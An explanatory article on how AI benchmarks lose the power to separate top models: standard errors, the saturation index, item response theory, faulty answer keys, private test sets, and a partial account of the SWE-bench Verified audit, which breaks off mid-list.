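# When a Benchmark Is Too Easy to Tell Models Apart: Saturation, and Models That Score Higher on Another Dataset's Test Than on Their Own

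## What a benchmark must do to tell models apart

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models (trained AI systems). The tasks may be photographs to label or exam questions to answer. An evaluator runs each model on all of them and usually reports the share it got right. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes how these scores now feed into decisions about deployment, investment and policy. The scores are useful for those decisions only if better models score measurably higher. Most benchmarks stop meeting this condition within years or even months of their release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable. This could mean either that the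 models have become about equally good or that the tests have become too easy to show which one is better.

A school exam can illustrate the vocabulary. Anna learns fractions from a workbook with worked solutions, which is her *training set*. At the end of term she takes an exam made up of exercises that the publisher wrote for the same workbook but left out of the printed copy. This exam is her *native test set* because it is held-out material from the same source as her training set. Another school teaches fractions from a different book and has its own exam. That exam is a *transfer set* for Anna because it covers the same subject but comes from a source she never studied. Each question on either exam is an *item*.

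Suppose the answer key to a 100-item exam on fractions is wrong in three places. A pupil who knows fractions perfectly gets 97, which is the exam's *ceiling*, the highest score attainable in practice. If no question is harder than a half plus a half, Anna and the best mathematician in the school both get 97. The exam then has no *discriminative power*, meaning it cannot separate the two by more than its measurement error.

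The word "native" comes from computer vision. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, by Torralba and Efros, used it for test images from the same dataset as a model's training images. Many current language model benchmarks have no training set of their own, so the contrast between native and transfer does not apply to them directly.

### Why an easy test squeezes differences

Ho and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The curve is steepest there and flattens toward both ends. Its slope at a score s is α·s(1 − s), so a small gain in capability raises the score less than a sixth as much at 96 percent as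 at 50 percent.

Ho and colleagues expect, for instance, that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models would both ace WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, although their scale puts o3 ahead by roughly five months of frontier progress. FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems likewise can't separate two early language models that would both get zero. Errors in the answer key can make scores level off below 100 percent, and guessing raises the lowest scores to about 25 percent when each question has four choices. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for "capability" is a simplification, but strong models' scores would bunch together near the top even without it.

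If scores were exact, the squeeze would be harmless, and an evaluator could just read off more decimals. They are not exact, because a benchmark holds only some of the questions it might have held. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool and asks how far the score would wander from one draw to the next. The typical size of that chance variation is the *standard error*. For a share s of correct answers on n independent items it is

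SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and for the difference between two models' scores, treated as independent, it is

SE(difference) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² ).

By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap that large about one time in twenty.

Suppose model B has 1.5 times model A's odds of success on every item, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the S-curve, a fixed step in capability multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so B is better than A by the same step on any test with the same slope. On a hard test of 500 equally difficult items, A scores 50 percent. Its odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1.5 to 1, so B scores 60 percent. On an easy test of 500 items, A scores 96 percent. Its odds are 24 to 1 and B's are 36 to 1, so B scores 97.3 percent.

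| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 50% | 96% |
| Score of model B | 60% | 97.3% |
| Gap | 10 points | 1.3 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Gap in standard errors | about 3.2 | about 1.1 |

On the easy test, B's lead falls from 50 items to six or seven out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. The standard error also shrinks, but only in proportion to the square root of s(1 − s), while the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to s(1 − s) itself. To separate the models as reliably as the hard test does, the easy test would need about 3,900 items. With about 1,500, the expected gap would reach 1.96 standard errors, but an evaluator would still miss the difference half the time.

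Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference *power*. Under fairly favourable assumptions, Miller finds that a test needs about 970 items to detect a three-point difference four times out of five, and he recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The number rises as scores get higher. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that going from 98 to 98.1 percent removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80 to 81. They estimate that detecting the smaller step takes two orders of magnitude more data. That looks too high, because the formula above gives a factor of about 12. The increase would be a hundredfold only if the two models' answers differed as often at 98 percent as at 80, which is unlikely because the models make far fewer errors at 98.

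This problem predates chatbots. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tests. On GLUE's three smallest test sets, the average reported improvement was well below the smallest improvement the test could reliably detect.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula for the difference tends to overstate the uncertainty. Two models usually take the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong, so part of the sampling error affects both scores equally and cancels out. A paired analysis accounts for this by comparing the models item by item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared model pairs on many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. On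 HumanEval, a programming test of 164 items, pairing cuts the smallest significant gap from 11 points to 8. Averaging over repeated answers as well cuts it to between 2 and 4. Applied to the four scores in the table, Wang's rule gives a gap of about 4.5 standard errors on the harder test and about 1.5 on the easy one, which is still too small to tell the models apart.

In other cases the formula gives a standard error that is too small. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, allowing for the grouping raised Miller's standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. The formula can also understate uncertainty on small tests. If a model gets all 20 questions right, s(1 − s) is zero and so is the standard error, as if the score were perfectly certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova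 (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 items the usual 95 percent interval contains the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 20 right answers out of 20 runs from about 84 percent to 100.

In practice, evaluations seem to understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. A small gap between the top models on a leaderboard may therefore not be enough to tell them apart without an item-by-item comparison.

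### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *saturated* when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is in *stagnation*. For example, a 500-item test has stagnated if the top five models all score between 41 and 43 percent. None of them has mastered the task, and they may score alike because they share a weakness or because the test is noisy or partly broken. A new kind of model can end a stagnation by scoring clearly higher than the others, but a saturated test leaves little room for a higher score.

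Nobody knows the ceiling exactly, since that would take a full audit of the answer key. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in. This is practical, but it makes the second condition nearly automatic, because models that tie with the leader always score close to it. Their saturation index, a number that rises as the top scores bunch together, can therefore be high for a test on which every model does badly, as they acknowledge. To distinguish saturation from stagnation, one still has to look at the scores themselves and at whatever is known about errors in the answer key.

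*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead measures discriminative power as the spread of scores among models of the same period, and treats a benchmark as saturated when the spread goes to zero. Spread alone is less informative than spread relative to error, because a two-point spread is much stronger evidence of a real difference on a test of 50,000 items than on a test of 200.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is clearly saturated. Vals AI has stopped adding new models to its public leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), for this reason. As of September 2026, the top model on the leaderboard had scored 95.45 percent, and at least the next 16 models were within 1.96 standard errors of that score, by the unpaired formula. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also calls the test clearly saturated.

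GPQA Diamond kept separating models long after they had overtaken human experts, which shows why matching human performance is neither saturation nor stagnation. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the score of experts with PhDs as 65 percent. On the Vals AI leaderboard, o1 already exceeds that with 73.2 percent. GPT-5 scores 85.6 percent, and the gaps from o1 to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to the leader are each about three standard errors wide. Epoch AI notes that some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no natural stopping point at the human level.

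Human baselines are often unreliable. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined those of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. On most tasks, people had answered only a sample of the items given to the models, in one case 3 percent. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some of the answer keys contained errors. Such a baseline measures how well certain people did under certain conditions. It has no fixed relation to the benchmark's ceiling and doesn't show whether two models differ by more than chance.

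### Ranking models and measuring the right thing

A benchmark can stop ranking models and still measure the right thing, though people often assume that a saturated benchmark must have been a bad one. Bowman and Dahl list statistical power and validity as separate requirements. They call a benchmark *valid* if a clearly higher score on it is strong evidence of being better at the task itself.

At Anna's school, a fractions exam written in long, tangled sentences might rank the pupils very consistently from year to year, but by how well they read. That exam has discriminative power but little validity. A plain, fair exam on which the whole class gets 97 is valid but has little discriminative power, and the most likely explanation for the scores is that the teacher taught fractions well. Similarly, Akhtar and colleagues say that if an AI benchmark is valid, top scores that converge near the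 ceiling can mean that models have mastered the task.

The two claims also call for different evidence. Item counts and standard errors can establish whether a test still separates the top models, but not whether it is valid, and Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test for validity. The two faults often occur together. Bowman and Dahl were writing about leaderboards where scores had passed human level while the top-scoring systems still failed simple checks of the skills being tested.

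Two warning signs can suggest that a test set is too easy. The first is that the top models' scores crowd together near the maximum. The second is that a model trained on another dataset scores higher on this test set than on its own. We would expect the model to do better on data like its training data, so the higher score suggests that this test set may be too easy.

Either sign can occur without the other. Scores on GPQA Diamond are bunched together, but it has no training set, so no model has a native score to compare. Torralba and Efros's experiments on finding people in photographs show only the second sign. A classifier they trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 out of 100 on its native test set, far below a ceiling, and 76.7 on Caltech101's test images.

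## Evidence from leaderboards: measuring saturation from the top scores

A leaderboard usually shows one score per model and no results for single items, so an evaluator has to judge from a few percentages whether the best models have become indistinguishable. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) describes how benchmarks plateau but gives no numerical criterion for saturation. Akhtar and colleagues provide one, the saturation index, which they computed for 60 language model benchmarks.

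### How the index works

The index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the size of gap that chance could produce. Call the best score s₁, the fifth-best s₅ and the number of items n. Akhtar and colleagues first replace n with a smaller "effective" size, its square root, and put that into the usual formula for the standard error of a difference:

SE(gap) = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

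They then divide the observed gap by this error and turn the result into a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

If all five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls toward 0. Saturation is very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that. The comparison uses five models because three give unstable results and a longer list would mix older models with the current best.

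Suppose the best model on a benchmark of 10,000 items scores 95 percent and the fifth-best scores 94. The effective size is 100, so the standard error of the gap is 3.2 points, the one-point gap is 0.31 standard errors, and S is 0.91. But the leader got 100 more items right than the fifth model did. With the true size of 10,000, the standard error is 0.32 points, the gap is 3.1 standard errors, and S is practically zero.

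| Size used in the formula | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (test size ignored) | 32 points | 0.03 | 0.999 | very high |
| 100 (square root) | 3.2 points | 0.31 | 0.91 | very high |
| 10,000 (true size) | 0.32 points | 3.1 | 0.00007 | very low |

The same two scores thus land in the top class or the bottom class depending on one modelling choice.

### Which test size to use

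Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the true sizes would give the largest tests tiny standard errors and artificially low saturation. This is a weak reason, because large tests do measure more precisely, which is why people build them.

A better defence would be that some errors don't shrink as a test grows. Two laboratories may word their prompts differently, for instance, and that difference affects all 10,000 items. Solomon Messing estimates that typical standard errors are 40 to 60 percent too small, which would mean multiplying them by 1.7 to 2.5, but the square root multiplies them by 10 for a test of 10,000 items. With Messing's correction, the one-point gap in the example is 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors, which gives an S of 0.21 to 0.03. Those values count as low saturation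 even though the gap would fail the conventional test for a real difference throughout that range, so the names of the classes are a problem too.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices matter by recomputing the index with three models instead of five, and with other effective sizes:

| Change from the standard setting | Rank correlation with the standard index | Benchmarks that stay in the same class |
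|---|---|---|
| Three top models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Test size ignored | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| True test size | 0.92 | 18.3% |

They conclude that the ordering of benchmarks is stable and that most changes are between neighbouring classes. The ordering does hold up well, so the index is reasonable for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are, but it is poor for deciding whether a given benchmark is saturated, because 49 of the 60 change class when the formula uses the true test size. Ignoring test size makes the standard errors so large that almost any five scores count as tied. This probably explains why only 14 benchmarks keep their class when test size is ignored, since the same number had very high saturation to begin with.

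Recomputing the index for five of the study's benchmarks shows how far the classes can move:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | S with square root | S with true size | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench (regularly renewed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
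| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 | 8.7 |

The last column shows that the first and fifth models on MATH-500 and on LiveBench are within 1.96 standard errors of each other, so neither test separates them. On LiveCodeBench they are 2.9 standard errors apart, but the published index classes LiveCodeBench as highly saturated.

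A benchmark counts as highly saturated when R, which is calculated with the enlarged errors, is below about 0.6. In ordinary standard errors, the cutoff is 0.6 times the fourth root of n. This equals the conventional 1.96 at about 116 items, and rises to 2.8 at 500 items and 6 at 10,000. The conventional threshold is somewhat lenient here, because the first and fifth models are the extremes of a group. A test designed for the range of five scores requires about 2.7 standard errors, which the index's cutoff matches at about 435 items. Most benchmarks much larger than that can count as highly saturated even when these models differ by more than chance.

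### Bunched scores below the ceiling

The index does not measure whether the top scores are near the ceiling, which is the second condition for saturation. LiveBench has the highest index in the table above, 0.99, but its top scores are around 79 percent, which fits stagnation better than saturation. The study still counts it among the saturated benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a test where stagnation later ended. They attribute the plateau on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, partly to grading that rejected some correct solutions.

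Without that check, the index can be misleading, as it was for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The study's data sheet lists top scores from 87.7 down to 82.9 percent. With the test's 198 items, these scores give an index of 0.88, which would mean the test was already highly saturated. (The data sheet gives 564 items, which is wrong for this test, but the index would still be 0.80.) The leader on the Vals AI leaderboard has since scored almost eight points higher than the study's top score, so that score was a poor estimate of the highest achievable score. Different test conditions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the two sources agree closely on GPT-5, at 85.4 and 85.6 percent.

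Estimating the ceiling from the trend in top scores has not worked much better. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits growth curves to the record scores on five benchmarks. The best-fitting curve for GPQA Diamond levels off at 92 percent, which models have since passed, and the one for HumanEval levels off at 104 percent, which is impossible. Each curve uses ten data points or fewer, which leaves the upper end of an S-curve very uncertain.

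*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) reuses the index, plotting each benchmark's saturation against its best score, separately for programming, mathematics, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all have near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks have top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one of them are highly saturated. Two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, also combine high saturation with middling top scores.

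Majumdar interprets the low plateaus as signs of a *reliability ceiling*, defined as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output Y that the prompt X removes. A sum such as 17 + 25 has a ceiling of 1, because the prompt fully determines the answer. A request for a moving poem has a lower ceiling, because the right output depends partly on the reader. On this account, models get similar scores on writing tests because no model can do better with the information it has.

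That explanation is plausible, but bunched scores are weak evidence for it. The models might share a weakness that a later model will overcome, as happened on GPQA Diamond. Supporting the stronger claim would require a separate measure of how far the prompt determines the answer, such as how often skilled people agree on it.

The standard error formula may also exaggerate saturation on writing tests. It uses s(1 − s) as the variance, which is correct when every answer is either right or wrong. Akhtar and colleagues also apply it to scores with partial credit, such as BLEU, which rates a translation by its overlap with a reference. For scores between 0 and 1, s(1 − s) is the largest variance possible, and the true variance is often much smaller. If the average sentence scores 0.4 and a typical sentence is within 0.15 of that, the formula makes the standard error more than three times too large,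 which can make good and mediocre systems look tied.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measures spread by the standard deviation of scores, which avoids standard errors but depends on which models are compared. If five leading models all score 95 percent and five small models released that year all score 70, the standard deviation is 12.5 points. The benchmark then appears to distinguish models well, although it can't separate any of the leaders. The measure is reasonable for the paper's purpose of studying how scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together across many models. For choosing among the best models, the gap between the top scores, measured in ordinary standard errors, is more useful.

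### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues studied which kinds of benchmark saturate. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that model developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-based ones that appeared in at least five reports and had up-to-date leaderboards, then added widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, answer format and how its questions were written.

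Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Given how the classes shift, that share of nearly half is specific to this index, not a general rate of saturation. The sample may also be missing some of the most saturated tests, because developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once all models do well on it, and the study required recent scores. It excluded BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, for lack of leaderboard data.

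Larger tests had lower saturation. This is sound in principle, but it follows partly from the formula, which includes the number of items. If a benchmark had four times as many items and exactly the same scores, its index would be squared, so a high index of 0.7 would become a moderate 0.49. The correlation is therefore not an independent finding about large tests, and its size depends on the choice of the square root in the formula.

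**Age.** The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9 percent among those up to two years old to 54.5 percent among those over five, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The three age groups average 20 benchmarks each, so the first increase amounts to two or three benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues report that the trend is not statistically significant. The link with age is clearer in a regression that includes many properties. The regression accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the index, but a close fit is not hard to get with 60 benchmarks and nine kinds of predictor.

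Older benchmarks are probably more saturated, regardless of how strong this particular evidence is, but the reason is less certain. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers optimize against a fixed test year after year until the scores converge, though they add that their data do not identify the cause. A simpler possibility is that people design benchmarks for the models of the day, so a test from 2018 is easy for a model from 2025 even if nobody has optimized for it. Ho and colleagues' S-curve predicts this bunching of scores from capability and difficulty alone. Separating the two explanations would require comparing old and new benchmarks of equal difficulty.

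The 24 benchmarks written by experts had lower saturation than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that resisted saturation for a long time. This is the most practical of the findings, but the evidence for it is weak, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older and only age and test size had consistent effects in the regression. Difficulty is again a likely explanation, since experts can write questions that crowd workers can't. GPQA Diamond was also written by experts, but it still saturated once models had learned graduate-level science.

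The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks that give models fixed choices and 31 that require them to write out an answer. However, a comparison of this size reliably detects only a very large effect, of about 36 percentage points in the share of saturated benchmarks. It would miss a 20-point difference about two times out of three. So the result rules out a very large benefit from open answers, but they could still help somewhat.

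### Do private test sets help?

The study's most disputed finding is that public and private benchmarks show no statistically meaningful difference in saturation. Many developers train their models on much of the public internet, so published test questions can end up in the training data, a problem called *contamination*. Keeping the questions private is the obvious precaution, but Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators not to rely on it as a long-term defence. Their conference slides put this more bluntly, listing the benefit of private test sets among the myths, with "No protective effect" once the general character of the questions is known.

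The data can't support so firm a statement. The conference version of the paper counts eight private benchmarks out of 60, and a revised version counts four. Suppose none of the four were saturated, so that all 29 saturated benchmarks were public. If privacy made no difference, the chance of that outcome would be 6.5 percent under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. This is above the customary 5 percent threshold, so a count with four private benchmarks could not have shown a significant benefit, however large the benefit was. With eight, it could have done so only if at most one were saturated. Comparing the index values uses more information than a count, but it too could easily miss a large effect in so small a group.

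Truong, Wang and colleagues make the case for private benchmarks in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Two of them, Reuel and Koyejo, also worked on the saturation study. They cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Memorized solutions would explain that pattern. They also treat evaluation as a game in which the benchmark's creator moves first and the developer then adapts. In many economic models of such games, hiding part of the test or making it random reduces the developer's incentive to work on the score alone. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the assumptions, and that openness can be the better policy if developers respond to a known test by really improving their models.

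The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because one is about contamination and the other is about saturation. Contamination inflates scores, while saturation leaves them too close together to tell models apart, whatever the cause. If five models score 95 percent on a secret test without having seen the answers, the test is saturated but not contaminated. If leaked answers lift one model ten points above its rivals on a public test, the ranking is wrong, but the saturation index is low because the scores are well spread. The index therefore can't show whether keeping a test secret prevents inflated scores, which is the main reason for secrecy.

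Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Students forget most of the questions on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, but an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send its developer every question. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer could store the questions and train on them later. Outsiders also can't check a secret test for errors, or for bias toward a company that pays the organization running it. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the questions and answer keys private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. This seems sensible, although outsiders still couldn't find errors in the answer keys.

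A better experiment would give the same models a public and a private test of the same skill. Speech recognition now has something close to this. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced private English recordings from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, to supplement the leaderboard's public ones. The default average still uses only the public recordings, but readers can include the private ones and see how the results change. A model that then drops well down the ranking may have been tuned to the public tests. The private recordings might also be harder for that model, for instance because they contain other accents. The comparison would be cleaner if both sets came from a random split of one collection.

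## Evidence from single questions: which still separate models and which are wrong

A total score gives every question equal weight. An evaluator who has each model's result on each question can identify which questions still separate the leading models and which probably have a wrong answer in the key. The usual tool is *item response theory*, which psychologists developed because exam questions differ in difficulty and in how much they reveal about a pupil.

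### Item response theory

In a common form, the theory gives the probability that a model solves an item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. This is the S-curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks, applied to one item at a time. With a = 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds 27 percent of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 88 and 12 percent, so the item separates the two models better.

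The amount that one answer reveals about a model's ability is the item's *information*:

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is the square of the curve's slope, aP(1 − P), divided by the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, P(1 − P). Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total.

With the discrimination parameter a = 1, an item that a model solves half the time carries 0.25 units of information. An item that it solves 96 percent of the time carries 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.038 units, about 15 percent as much. To estimate ability with a standard error of 0.2, an evaluator needs 25 units, which takes 100 items that the model solves 50 percent of the time, about 650 at 96 percent, or about 2,500 at 99 percent.

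Because P depends on the model as well as the item, no item is uninformative for every model. A grade-school sum that cannot separate the best models may still separate small ones that run on a phone. A benchmark is therefore too easy only relative to a particular group of models.

Discrimination can also be negative, meaning that stronger models fail the item more often. A wrong answer key on a multiple-choice question can cause this. A weak model that guesses among four choices will pick the one wrongly marked as correct a quarter of the time, while a strong model that knows the answer never will. Because the information formula squares the discrimination *a*, such an item can carry as much information as a sound one, but a percentage score counts it in favour of the weaker model.

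### A lead that rests on 30 items

Suppose two models take a benchmark of 1,000 items. Every model on the leaderboard solves 940 of them, and every model fails another 30 because the answer key is wrong. On each of the last 30, exactly one of the two models is right.

| Items | Number | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by all models | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| Wrong key, failed by all | 30 | 0 | 0 |
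| Contested | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 958 | 952 |

Model A scores 95.8 percent on the leaderboard and model B scores 95.2 percent, and their ranking depends entirely on the 30 items, 3 percent of the test, that only one of them answered correctly. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss, and the standard error of the difference would be √30, or about 5.5 items. A's lead of six items is therefore about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would split 30 items at least this unevenly about 36 percent of the time. The split would have to be at least 21 to 9 to count as significant.

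The unpaired formula puts A's lead at only 0.65 standard errors. A paired comparison raises it to 1.1, which is still not significant because there are so few contested items, those that only one model solves. Adding 10,000 items that both models solve would not change the paired result. If A kept winning 60 percent of the contested items, its lead would become significant at about 96 of them, which would take a benchmark of 3,200 items with the same mix.

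The ranking is also very sensitive to errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on three of A's 18 wins, and B gave the correct answer on all three. Correcting those three answers out of 1,000 leaves the models tied at 15 wins each.

### What researchers have found by fitting items

In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania and colleagues (2021) applied the theory to 29 datasets and 18 language models. They found that SNLI and MNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another, no longer distinguished strong models, while HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, still did. In the same year, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues argued in *Evaluation examples are not equally informative* that leaderboards should account for such differences between items. They also used fitted item parameters to find annotation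 errors.

A more recent study shows why the method is appealing and how much data it needs. In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 detectors, programs that try to recognize machine-written text. They took 16,000 human texts from scientific abstracts, stories, news articles and customer reviews, and had a language model write a continuation from the first 30 words of each. The detectors then classified all 32,000 texts. The analysis treats the texts as test items and the detectors as test-takers.

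A single ability would describe these detectors poorly. The detector Rank, for example, has an AUC of 0.876 on scientific abstracts but only 0.511 on customer reviews. (AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Zhao and colleagues used cross-validation to set the number of abilities at five per detector, with five discriminations and five difficulties per text.

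They report that human and machine texts occupy different but overlapping regions of the space of item parameters. These parameters are much more strongly associated with whether a human or a machine wrote the text (Wilks' lambda of 0.37, where lower values mean a stronger association) than with the text's subject area (0.89) or length (0.97). They also chose 2,088 texts, 6.5 percent of the total, on which the detectors' accuracies follow a pattern similar to that on the full set.

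Each text's ten parameters are estimated from only 14 right-or-wrong results. These can form at most 16,384 different patterns, so many of the 32,000 texts have identical results and the statistical model can't distinguish them. The estimation procedure supplements the data with assumptions about how the parameters are distributed, but estimates for single texts remain uncertain.

The strong association with human or machine authorship may also arise simply because some detectors favor one label. RoBERTa-Large, one of the detectors, has an accuracy of 50.5 percent and an F1 score of 0.665. (F1 combines the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of texts it labels as machine-written that really are.) These figures imply that it labels about 98 percent of machine texts as machine-written, and about 97 percent of human texts too. Machine texts are then easy for this detector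 and human texts are hard, although it can barely tell them apart. Several detectors leaning one way or the other would be enough to give the two groups of texts different parameters.

The same problem affects the detectors' main ability score, which closely follows F1. DetectGPT has the best AUC of all 14 detectors and the third-best accuracy, but the lowest main ability score, less than half of RoBERTa-Large's. Zhao and colleagues interpret this score as a general ability aligned with performance at a fixed threshold, but detectors seem to score higher partly because they flag text as AI-generated more often.

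The smaller benchmark is useful if it works for new detectors, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this. A random sample of 2,088 texts would also preserve most of the ranking, because it would estimate each detector's accuracy with a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the accuracies range from 50.5 to 65.6 percent. Several detectors score higher on the chosen subset than on the full set, a drawback that a random sample would avoid. The item parameters also can't show why a text separates detectors, and the reason might be its style or just a formatting cue.

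### Wrong keys and false ceilings

Errors in a benchmark's answer key keep even a flawless model below 100 percent, so progress can seem to have stopped when it hasn't. Evaluators who know about these errors can also mistakenly blame them for every remaining failure. The blog post *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* warns about this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Models had reached about 95 percent, and people tended to dismiss the remaining failures as errors in the key.

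In *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, Vendrow and colleagues (2024) revised fifteen popular benchmarks to minimize wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems on these "platinum" benchmarks, so at least some of the errors near the supposed ceiling came from the models rather than from faulty questions.

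Faulty items can hide such errors even when they don't favour either model. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 items are sound, and that model A solves all of them while model B fails ten. On the sound items alone, the gap is ten items and its standard error is √10, so the gap equals 3.2 standard errors. The other 50 items are faulty, and each model passes half of them by luck. The models will disagree on about 25 of these, but neither gains on average, so the expected gap is still ten items. Its standard error rises to √35, however, so the gap is now only 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

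Checking thousands of answer keys by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers use the pattern of models' answers to decide where to look. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* assumes that an average score adequately summarizes a model's performance. If so, a single ability underlies all the items, and item statistics should fall within certain ranges. An item that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones, for example, is suspicious. The method flags such items, a language model makes a first pass through them, and human experts review the rest. Stanford AI Lab reports that, across nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the items ranked most suspicious were flawed.

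That is a good rate for deciding what to review, but deleting flagged items automatically would be risky. An item may look odd because it tests a different skill from the others, as the detectors' results on different kinds of text suggest. The method also can't tell a wrong key from a very hard question if every model fails the item, as happens with the 30 wrongly keyed items in the 1,000-item example. Somebody has to work out the answers to those items to find out which they are.

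### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how large the effect of faulty items can be, even after careful vetting. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it can't see. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the problems, with three reviewing each one. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and explained why it had stopped reporting scores on it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

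OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests are too narrow and demand details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imports a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
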